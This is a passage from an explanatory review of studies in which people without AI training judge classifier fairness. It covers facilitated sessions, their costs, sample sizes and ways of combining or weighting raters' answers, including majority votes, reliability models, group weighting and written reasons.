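In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn such disagreements into a decision. EARN stands for "explain, ask, review and negotiate". Eighteen people without a background in AI each spent an hour learning about eight fairness measures for a credit classifier and ranking their top three. The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree.

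All three teams reached a decision, but in different ways. The first voted to eliminate the least popular measures and then debated the remaining two. Members of the second took turns explaining their choices, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. Two people dominated the third team's debate. Every team chose to combine counterfactual fairness with equal selection rates among comparable applicants, though the teams disagreed about which should come first. The second team added a third measure, which requires that similar people get the same prediction.

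The individual rankings already showed much of this result. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, equal selection rates among comparable applicants scored 36, and the next measure scored 23. The team session added an order of priority and some reasons, such as one member's argument that "similar" is hard to explain to applicants. It may also have hidden disagreement, because combining measures lets everyone keep their favourite. The teams did not have to say what to give up if no classifier could satisfy both.

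Eight of the 18 people found the tool cognitively challenging. One called comparing the measures "mind-twisting".

### Writing their own criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people to write their own tests of fairness for a credit classifier. The researcher first explained the attributes and the classifier in plain language, then asked each person what fairness meant to them. Participants received cards explaining eight standard fairness measures only after answering. With the researcher's help, each participant turned their idea into a criterion that a computer could check and saw whether the classifier met it.

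The 18 people each spent about 95 minutes and wrote 47 criteria in total. Fifteen of the criteria used a measure from the cards unchanged, and eight combined several measures. One person, for example, required that unskilled workers with good credit be as likely as other workers with good credit to get a "good" prediction. Six criteria were new measures of the classifier's results. The other 18 concerned how the classifier works, and 10 of these ruled out the use of certain attributes.

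Raters could not have expressed most of these rules just by agreeing or disagreeing with decisions. But a clear rule can still fail to do what the person who stated it wants. Cheng and colleagues note that removing race from the data may achieve little if postcode is a good guide to race. The session tested whether people could state a criterion, not whether they would keep it after learning about such problems.

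The cards may also have influenced people, since about half of participants' criteria used or combined measures printed on the cards. The researchers told participants that the cards were only examples, and people in a pilot reported that seeing common measures helped them without influencing their criteria. But people often don't notice such influence, and the study had no comparison group without cards.

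Participants then took a ten-question multiple-choice test about fairness and scored 88.9 out of 100 on average. This is far better than in most comprehension studies, but they took the test straight after the teaching, and nobody took it beforehand. The FairAware study also found that people who choose the right definition often can't explain it.

Overall workload averaged 7.00 out of 21, which the researchers describe as low, but this average is pulled down by physical demand, at 2.72. Mental demand averaged 11.89, and seven of the 18 people rated it 15 or higher. So the session was hard work for many people, though less so than the 20-minute task that Taka and colleagues set. The classifier in the guided session had fewer attributes, and people had more time and a researcher to help, so it's unclear which of these made the difference.

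### More than yes or no

In these studies, dozens of people with no background in AI chose measures, set limits and gave sensible reasons. This refutes the strongest version of the overload claim, that people without training can only say whether they agree. The studies are much weaker evidence about what most patients or defendants would do.

The participants were unusually well educated. Of the 30 people recruited for *I think this is fair*, 29 had a university degree, as did 14 of the 18 who wrote criteria. People with less education might have done worse, as they did in the tests by Saha and colleagues. Everyone in the guided credit studies was also paid and had volunteered for a long session about AI.

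The subject was also easier, since most adults know what savings and a job have to do with a loan. Few know what creatinine has to do with a kidney, and Telukunta and Nadendla's argument was mainly about technical attributes like this. None of these studies tested that argument.

It is also unclear how much people could have done alone. Luo and colleagues report in *I think this is fair* that all participants understood the tasks and completed them independently, but they judged this from what people said during the session, not from a separate test. Nine people said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand. In the study of people's own criteria, the prototype could not express the 10 criteria that excluded attributes, so a researcher had to program them during the session.

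A much better test of this question would randomly assign people to work with a facilitator, use the same materials without one, or do a simple agree/disagree task. It should include people with little schooling and give everyone the same comprehension test.

### Replacing the facilitator

Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *I think this is fair* that one-to-one sessions take too much time to use widely. The EARN researchers think people could do the individual part online, without a researcher. Taka and colleagues' experience suggests that a screen full of charts is not enough, at least when people are in a hurry. A language model could take over more of the facilitator's work by answering questions, asking people for their reasons and turning an idea into a criterion. Programming the criterion is probably the easiest part for a current model.

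Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested the basic idea by having language models ask people about their preferences in three areas, including moral reasoning. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and people said answering took less effort. This suggests that a task can become easier and more informative at the same time. But these people were not judging a classifier, and reported effort is a poor guide to understanding.

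The main danger is that a model acting as interviewer leads the person. A question like "Should women and men get loans equally often?" supplies both the group and the measure, and the person may simply agree. Rewriting a person's answer can lead them more subtly. Someone who says "treat women the same" might want equal selection rates, or might want each woman's prediction to stay the same if she were a man. If the model's rewrite assumes one of these meanings, a person who can't tell the two apart will probably confirm it. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, crowd workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels followed them closely, so this risk is real. Human facilitators can lead people too, but each one affects only a few sessions, while a model with a slight bias would push everyone in the same direction.

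A developer can reduce the second problem by having the model present a case where the two meanings differ. For example, the classifier might accept fewer women only because fewer of them have savings, and the person says whether that is fair. To measure how much the model leads people, the developer can vary its examples at random. Suppose half the people hear an example about gender and the other half one about age. If 60 percent of the first half and 40 percent of the second then choose to protect gender, the example had a large effect.

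### Cost and what each design can claim

Payments to participants differ less than the time that researchers spend.

| Study | People | Time per person | Payment per person | Researcher's time in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taka and colleagues, second experiment | 66 | 35 minutes | about £6 | none |
| Luo and colleagues, EARN | 18 | 2 hours | £20 | about 21 hours |
| Luo and colleagues, choosing measures | 30 | 110 minutes | £15 | about 55 hours |
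| Luo and colleagues, writing criteria | 18 | 95 minutes | $20 | about 29 hours |

If a facilitator costs £25 an hour, a 110-minute session costs about £61 per person, roughly ten times as much as the online experiment. Including recruitment, transcription and analysis would widen the gap, since Luo and colleagues had to transcribe and code every session. A budget of £6,000 would pay for about 100 guided sessions or 1,000 online ones.

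Small samples work quite well for finding out what people might want, but poorly for measuring how common a view is. If one person in ten holds a view, a random sample of 18 has an 85 percent chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a sample of 26 has a 94 percent chance. But if half of a random sample of 26 people favour a measure, the true share could easily be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. With 1,000 people, the range is 47 to 53 percent.

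Both calculations assume random samples, and none of these studies used one. Recruiting through a university's social media can miss a view that is common only among people who left school early. A large online sample has the same weakness if such people rarely join the platform, and its narrow range would then be misleading.

The two designs work best in sequence. A developer could hold 20 or so guided sessions with people the classifier affects, including some with little education, and use their criteria to write the options for a short survey of a larger sample. Methods that infer preferences from a fixed list can omit the measure people care about, and basing the options on the sessions would make this less likely. The developer could then use the sessions to identify concerns and the survey to estimate how many people share them.

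## How many cases each person judges, and how answers are combined

A developer who wants to know how common a view is needs many answers in total, but each person doesn't have to give more than a few. Dressel and Farid had every worker judge 50 defendants. Judging ten each would have been less tiring, and each answer is usually more informative when people give fewer of them.

### Fewer cases, more people

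Suppose raters disagree with 35 percent of a loan classifier's refusals of women and 30 percent of its refusals of men. To detect this difference, a developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.35 − 0.30)²

judgements per group, or about 1,370. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that isn't there at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding one that is.

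This formula assumes independent judgements. But someone who objects to one refusal is somewhat more likely to object to the next, so the developer learns less from ten answers by one person than from one answer each by ten people. If two answers from the same rater have a correlation of ρ and each rater judges m cases, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements. The table uses ρ = 0.05, and its last column assumes 5 minutes of instructions and 30 seconds per case.

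| Cases per rater | Judgements per group | Raters per group | Raters' time per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,370 | 1,370 | 126 hours |
| 10 | 1,990 | 199 | 33 hours |
| 20 | 2,670 | 134 | 34 hours |
| 50 | 4,730 | 95 | 48 hours |

Going from 50 cases to 10 saves more than half of the judgements but requires twice as many raters. One case per rater is wasteful because people spend most of their time on instructions. The number of cases that takes the least time overall is

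m = √(instruction time / time per case × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

or about 14 here. If people needed 20 minutes to learn to read a donor's file, it would be about 28. A difficult subject therefore makes longer sessions more economical, although it also tires people sooner.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and a developer should estimate the real figure in a pilot. If it were 0.2, each group would need 384 raters judging 10 cases each, instead of 199.

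The table also assumes that each rater judges only one group. If everyone judges five women and five men, a strict rater is strict with both, and most of the strictness cancels out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. The study would then need about 260 raters in total instead of 398. The saving is smaller if some raters are strict only with women or only with men. Raters who see both groups may also guess the purpose of the study and try to look even-handed.

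Finally, each judgement has to concern a different case. Suppose 20 people judge each case and their answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.3. With 10 cases per rater, the developer would need about 9,800 judgements per group instead of 1,990. Having several people judge each case shows whether they agree about it, but estimating a rate across all cases then takes many more judgements.

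The simplest way to divide the work is to give each rater a random subset of the cases, drawn separately from each combination of group and outcome label so that rare combinations appear often enough. This works on a large scale. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* describes a survey in which 17,280 people each rated 20 random comments from a set of 107,620.

### Splitting the questionnaire

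Besides judging cases, raters often answer questions about themselves, their understanding and their workload. In a split questionnaire, or matrix design, everyone answers the same core questions, and different random groups answer different extra questions. For example, everyone could judge ten cases and report their age and schooling, while a third take a comprehension test, a third rate their workload and a third answer questions about trust in automation.

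Each group's averages remain representative because questions are assigned at random. But if nobody answers both the questions about trust and the questions about understanding, the developer can't tell whether people who trust automation understand the cases less well. For each pair of question sets the developer wants to compare, some raters therefore have to receive both. Andreadis and Kartsounidou (2020), in *The Impact of Splitting a Long Online Questionnaire on Data Quality*, note that researchers otherwise have to estimate a large amount of missing data.

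Andreadis and Kartsounidou tested a different kind of split, in which the same people were asked all the questions in two sittings. They surveyed 1,090 candidates from Greece's 2015 parliamentary election. About half received all 85 questions at once, which took around 50 minutes. The others received nine questions first, and those who finished got the remaining 76 at least 15 days later. Each part had a higher response rate than the full questionnaire, but fewer people completed both parts than completed the full version. This can happen because people drop out at both parts. If 60 percent complete the first part and 80 percent of those complete the second, only 48 percent have answered everything.

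Candidates who received the full version chose "neither agree nor disagree" more often and wrote shorter answers to open questions. The two versions did not differ significantly in skipped questions, rushed answers or identical answers down a grid. Several short sessions, as Verheyden and colleagues suggest, may therefore improve some answers, but the developer has to expect to lose people between sessions, which giving each person only one part avoids.

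### Checking the cases most likely to be wrong

A developer who wants to find mistakes, rather than measure how common they are, can choose cases instead of drawing them at random. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011), in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, studied how well small groups can find mistakes this way. They asked 48 students with little or no programming experience to check a classifier that sorted messages into four topics, such as cars and religion. Each set contained almost 200 messages, of which the classifier had labelled 85 to 88 percent correctly.

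Every student worked for 10 minutes in each of four conditions: alone, or with on-screen marks from one, six or 11 earlier testers. The earlier testers had each spent 10 minutes on the same messages. The software also extended people's marks to similar messages.

| Earlier testers | Total testing time | Errors found | Errors left | Errors the earlier testers marked as correct | Frustration (out of 21) |
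|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 12.7 | 15.8 | | 7.4 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 17.0 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 70 minutes | 21.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 120 minutes | 24.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

Larger groups left far fewer errors, but the benefit of adding people shrank quickly. Going from six earlier testers to 11 took 50 more minutes of people's time and found 2.3 more errors, partly because nobody had divided up the messages and people kept finding the same mistakes.

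Some of this duplication was useful. With six earlier testers, few messages had marks from several people, so a majority could rarely overrule someone who had approved a wrong label. With 11, more messages overlapped, and the majority's marks were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for six. Shinsel and colleagues suggest sending people first to the messages on which earlier testers disagree, where extra checks are most likely to change the result.

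The students did about the same amount of checking in every condition, but with six or more earlier testers they felt significantly less frustrated than when alone. They did not simply trust the others, since with 11 earlier testers, 87 percent of the messages they checked already had a mark. However, this also means that their answers were not independent. In a feedback study, raters who can see other people's objections may copy them, so the developer should hide those objections.

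The software also displayed how unsure the classifier was about each message. Groups of students who spent more than about five minutes with the messages sorted by uncertainty found roughly as many errors as groups of the next larger size made up of the other students. Sorting takes no extra effort, so it seems worthwhile, but the students chose whether to sort, and those who did may have been better testers.

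Oversampling cases the classifier is unsure about gives a misleading disagreement rate unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose a classifier is unsure about 200 of 1,000 cases, and raters disagree with half of those and a tenth of the rest. The true disagreement rate is 18 percent. If raters see 100 cases of each kind, they will disagree with 30 percent. Weighting the two kinds by their real shares brings the figure back to 18 percent, but this only works if raters also see some cases the classifier is sure about.

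Small groups tended to miss what Shinsel and colleagues call "surprise errors", wrong labels in which the classifier had at least 80 percent confidence. These errors matter for fairness too, because a classifier trained on biased decisions may repeat them with high confidence. A search that prioritizes low-confidence cases could therefore overlook the refusals that people most object to.

### Predicting the answers people did not give

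A developer can predict a person's answers instead of asking for more of them. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that lets ordinary users examine Perspective API, a classifier that scores how toxic online comments are. A user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The tool compares these ratings with those of the many people who labelled Perspective's training data, and predicts how the user would rate the other comments. This is collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to recommend products. The tool then shows the user where Perspective seems to disagree with them.

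Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains that the 20 comments cover the full range of toxicity, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable. Training the personal model takes about 30 seconds, and an audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as less familiar ones, such as Perspective flagging slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed.

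The accuracy of the predictions is less clear. Stanford HAI reports that the team showed 20 ratings to be enough, but gives no error rate. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, adjusting classifiers such as Perspective to individual people improved their accuracy by 86 percent on average. This relative gain shows how poorly one standard suits everyone, but not how often the adjusted classifiers were right.

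The error rate matters a lot because real disagreements may be rare. Suppose each comment is either toxic or not, a user disagrees with the classifier on 100 of 1,000 comments, and predictions of the user's opinion are right 80 percent of the time for every kind of comment.

| | User really disagrees | User really agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Tool predicts disagreement | 80 | 180 | 260 |

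If the true disagreement rate were 10 percent, the tool would report 26 percent, and more than two-thirds of the reported disagreements would be mistakes about the user. Even with 95 percent accuracy, it would report 14 percent, and about a third of the reported disagreements would be false.

IndieLabel partly guards against wrong predictions because users read the comments and choose which ones to report. They can discard a disagreement that the tool predicted wrongly, but are unlikely to notice a real one that it missed. A developer who wants to estimate the rate of disagreement should also have each person judge some random cases that the model has not used, and compare the answers with the predictions. If the predictions overstate disagreement by 16 points on those cases, the developer can subtract 16 points from the overall predicted rate.

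People with unusual opinions are probably the hardest to predict, because few others in the training data resemble them. The method also needs ratings from many people to train on. Perspective came with these, but nobody has a comparable collection of patients' opinions on kidney offers.

A model could also stand in for a whole group of people. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained models on the answers of different demographic groups and tested them on real people's answers. The question was whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different groups alike. On non-White people's answers, the model trained on other non-White people's answers scored 55.6 percent, and the model trained on White people's answers scored slightly higher, at 58.4 percent. Guessing scores 50 percent.

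These models predicted what people thought the average American would say, and many of the comments were deliberately contentious, so predicting people's own views in easier cases may work better. But a model trained on a group's answers isn't guaranteed to represent the group. A language model should at least pass the same check with real patients before a developer lets it answer as a patient.

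### Majority votes and models of reliability

When several people judge the same case, the developer can combine their answers by majority vote, which keeps the most common one. This is sensible when the question has a right answer and people make different mistakes, as in Dressel and Farid's experiment, where the vote was more accurate than the average worker.

A majority vote treats careful and careless raters alike. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that give more weight to reliable raters. The most influential is a model Dawid and Skene proposed in the late 1970s. It assumes that every case has one true label, which nobody can see, and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each answer for each true label. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another.

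A common way to fit the model starts from the majority's answers. The program compares each rater with these provisional labels to estimate how often the rater is wrong, then recalculates the labels with more weight on raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing much. In a simple version with two labels, where a rater is right with the same probability p whatever the true label, the rater's vote has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a rater who is right half the time.

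Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy causes problems when they disagree because they hold different views. Suppose ten raters judge 100 refused kidney offers, 20 of which the classifier refused because of the patient's age. Three older raters object to all 20 refusals, the seven younger raters accept them, and everyone mostly agrees about the rest. A model that treats the majority's view as the truth might estimate that the older raters are right 80 percent of the time and the younger ones 95 percent. An older rater's vote would then have less than half the weight of a younger rater's, even in cases where age plays no part.

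The program cannot determine from the answers that the three have a reason for objecting. Their objections are consistent, but so are the mistakes of someone who has misread the scale. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective true label does not always exist. They give medical diagnosis as an example, but whether a refusal is fair is a much clearer one.

Reliability models also need many answers per person, so they are hard to use when each rater judges only a few cases. With three labels, the full Dawid–Skene model estimates six separate numbers for each rater. With the ten-point COMPAS scale it estimates 90, far too many to estimate from ten answers.

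A developer who only wants a disagreement rate does not need to settle on one answer per case. If three out of ten raters object to every refusal, a majority vote gives a disagreement rate of zero, while a simple average of all the answers gives 30 percent. The average includes the minority's answers, along with any careless ones.

### How voting can widen a gap

Voting can also exaggerate differences between groups by turning a slight lean that all raters share into a firm decision. Suppose each rater calls 55 percent of Black defendants and 45 percent of white defendants "high risk", and the raters decide independently and without any real knowledge of the case. Averaging their answers gives a 10-point gap between the groups, however many people take part. Taking the majority answer gives a gap of about 19 points with five raters per defendant and about 36 points with 21.

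*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically, using demographic parity, another name for equal selection rates. When raters share a bias, the paper's upper limit on the gap in a small crowd's majority vote grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. But if there is a true label and enough raters are good at recognising it, the gap in the vote approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows. In a simulation with mostly competent raters, majority voting widened the gap with fewer than 15 raters and came close to the truth with more.

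Adding raters makes the combined vote more accurate if they know something about the case, but can make it less accurate if they share a prejudice. A developer can eventually check which applies when raters predict crime, but not when they give opinions about fairness, because there is no true label to compare the vote with.

Singer and colleagues propose a correction called FairCrowd. It takes the estimated probability that each case deserves the positive label, then raises the cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other, just enough to bring their selection rates within a chosen distance of each other. On Dressel and Farid's data, FairCrowd corrected the workers' majority votes in this way with little change in their F1 score.

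FairCrowd is useful for producing labels to train a new classifier if the developer has decided that the groups should have equal selection rates. Applying it to raters' objections would be a mistake, because if people object to more refusals of women than of men, making the two objection rates equal would erase the difference the developer was looking for.

### Giving groups equal weight

A plain average still depends on who takes part, and the study by Lerner and colleagues shows that this can matter for judgements of fairness. They recruited 1,000 people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged 20 pairs of often toxic comments. The comments in a pair said much the same thing about different groups, such as two religions. People chose between answers such as "it would be unfair to delete one of the comments, but not the other" and "it would be justifiable to delete either".

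People with less education were more likely to want equal treatment. Compared with people with a bachelor's degree, the odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school diploma and 0.56 times as high for people who had not finished high school. If 40 percent of people with a bachelor's degree accepted different treatment, about 34 percent and 27 percent of the other two groups would. People's own opinions also differed significantly by age and political views, but not by gender or race. The researchers had picked the 1,500 pairs that divided people most, so differences in ordinary cases could be smaller.

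Lerner and colleagues then compared two ways of learning from such answers. One model gave every answer equal weight, so groups with more raters had more influence. The other combined separate models for women, men, White people, Democrats and so on, and gave each model one vote. They tested both on 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, each with 5 to 377 people. The combined model did significantly better for nine of these and significantly worse for none.

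This supports giving groups equal weight, but the gain may instead have come from combining several models, which often improves predictions whatever the models are trained on. Accuracy also rose for some of the largest groups, which already had enough influence.

A developer can weight the answers directly when calculating a disagreement rate. Suppose 90 younger raters object to 20 percent of decisions and 10 older raters object to 60 percent. Counting every answer equally gives 24 percent, while counting the two age groups equally gives 40 percent. If half of the patients are older, 40 percent better estimates what patients think, but it depends heavily on ten people. Reporting 20 and 60 percent separately is more informative than either average and lets the developer see which group needs more raters.

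### Weighting by comprehension

Verheyden and colleagues suggested giving more weight to people who pass a comprehension test. If a rater wrongly believes that a high donor index means a good kidney, their objection to a refusal is based on a misunderstanding of the case. Confused answers can also distort the overall result. Suppose 30 percent of raters are confused and object at random half the time, while the rest object to 20 percent of decisions. The measured disagreement rate is then 29 percent, and removing the confused raters lowers it to 20 percent.

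The objection is that a test also selects people by education. Saha and colleagues found that people with more schooling scored higher, and Lerner and colleagues found that views on fairness vary with schooling. A developer who keeps only those who pass could therefore change the result even if everyone understood the cases well enough to judge them. If half of the less-schooled raters and four-fifths of the others pass, the test lowers a true rate of 30 percent to 27.7 percent, the same effect as the selective drop-out described earlier.

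Patients with little schooling may be the people the developer set out to hear from, since others rarely ask them. They can fail the test and still have a sound objection. For example, someone who can't define positive predictive value may still know what five years on dialysis are like. The test's format also partly determines whose opinion counts, as the FairAware results showed.

A test is easier to defend when it covers only facts that would reverse the meaning of an answer if misunderstood, such as which end of the scale is better. Someone who gets this wrong should see the explanation again and retry the test before the developer discards any of their answers. If many people still fail, the display probably needs fixing.

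The developer can also weight the remaining answers by schooling, as with drop-out, if people with similar schooling hold similar views whether or not they pass the test. Publishing the result with and without the weights shows readers how much it depends on the test. If the two figures differ a lot, the developer should talk to some of the people who failed before concluding that they were confused.

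### Asking for reasons

A written reason can help distinguish a considered objection from a slip. If three raters object to a refusal and all mention the patient's long wait, their objections are probably deliberate, even if seven others disagree. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) measured how much effort such reasons take and whether they improve the answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a rating, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it.

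| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Majority of five workers | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The accuracy figures come from the ratings alone, so having to give a reason seems to have made people more careful. Who took the task may also explain part of the gain. Both versions paid five cents per page, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked slower.

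The small difference in time applies to workers who had completed at least 20 pages, and only 8 percent did, so it is less relevant to a feedback study than it looks. Everyone was slower at first, and those who had to paste excerpts took longer to speed up. A rater who judges ten cases and then leaves will incur most of that initial delay. In earlier research that Kutlu and colleagues describe, asking people to mark the phrases behind their judgements doubled the time.

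In a third version, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and others saw both and either confirmed the rating or changed it. These reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first workers' errors and introduced none. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85 percent, about the same as a majority vote of five workers who gave only ratings. Adding a reviewer takes little extra work and improves answers to questions of fact, but on questions of opinion the reviewer might just adopt the first worker's view.

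Kutlu and colleagues also tried discarding ratings whose excerpts resembled nobody else's, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92 to 96 percent. But in a 2018 study, some of the same researchers had found that this kind of filtering lowered accuracy. If people were judging fairness, the filter would discard the ratings of anyone who objected for an uncommon reason, such as a patient who notices that the classifier ignores how far people have to travel.

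Having raters paste excerpts works better for web pages than for a short table about a loan applicant. The closest equivalent for a table is to have raters click on the attribute that mattered most to them, with a box for anything missing from the file. Clicking is quick and the results are easy to count, but a click on "age" doesn't show whether the rater thinks the person is too old or that age should not matter. A one-sentence reason would show this, but reading 1,990 of them at 30 seconds each takes about 17 hours.

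Asking each rater for a sentence on only one or two randomly chosen cases would cut that to a few hours. Raters should have to write the sentence whether they agree or disagree, since Beck and colleagues found that extra work for those who object can discourage objections.
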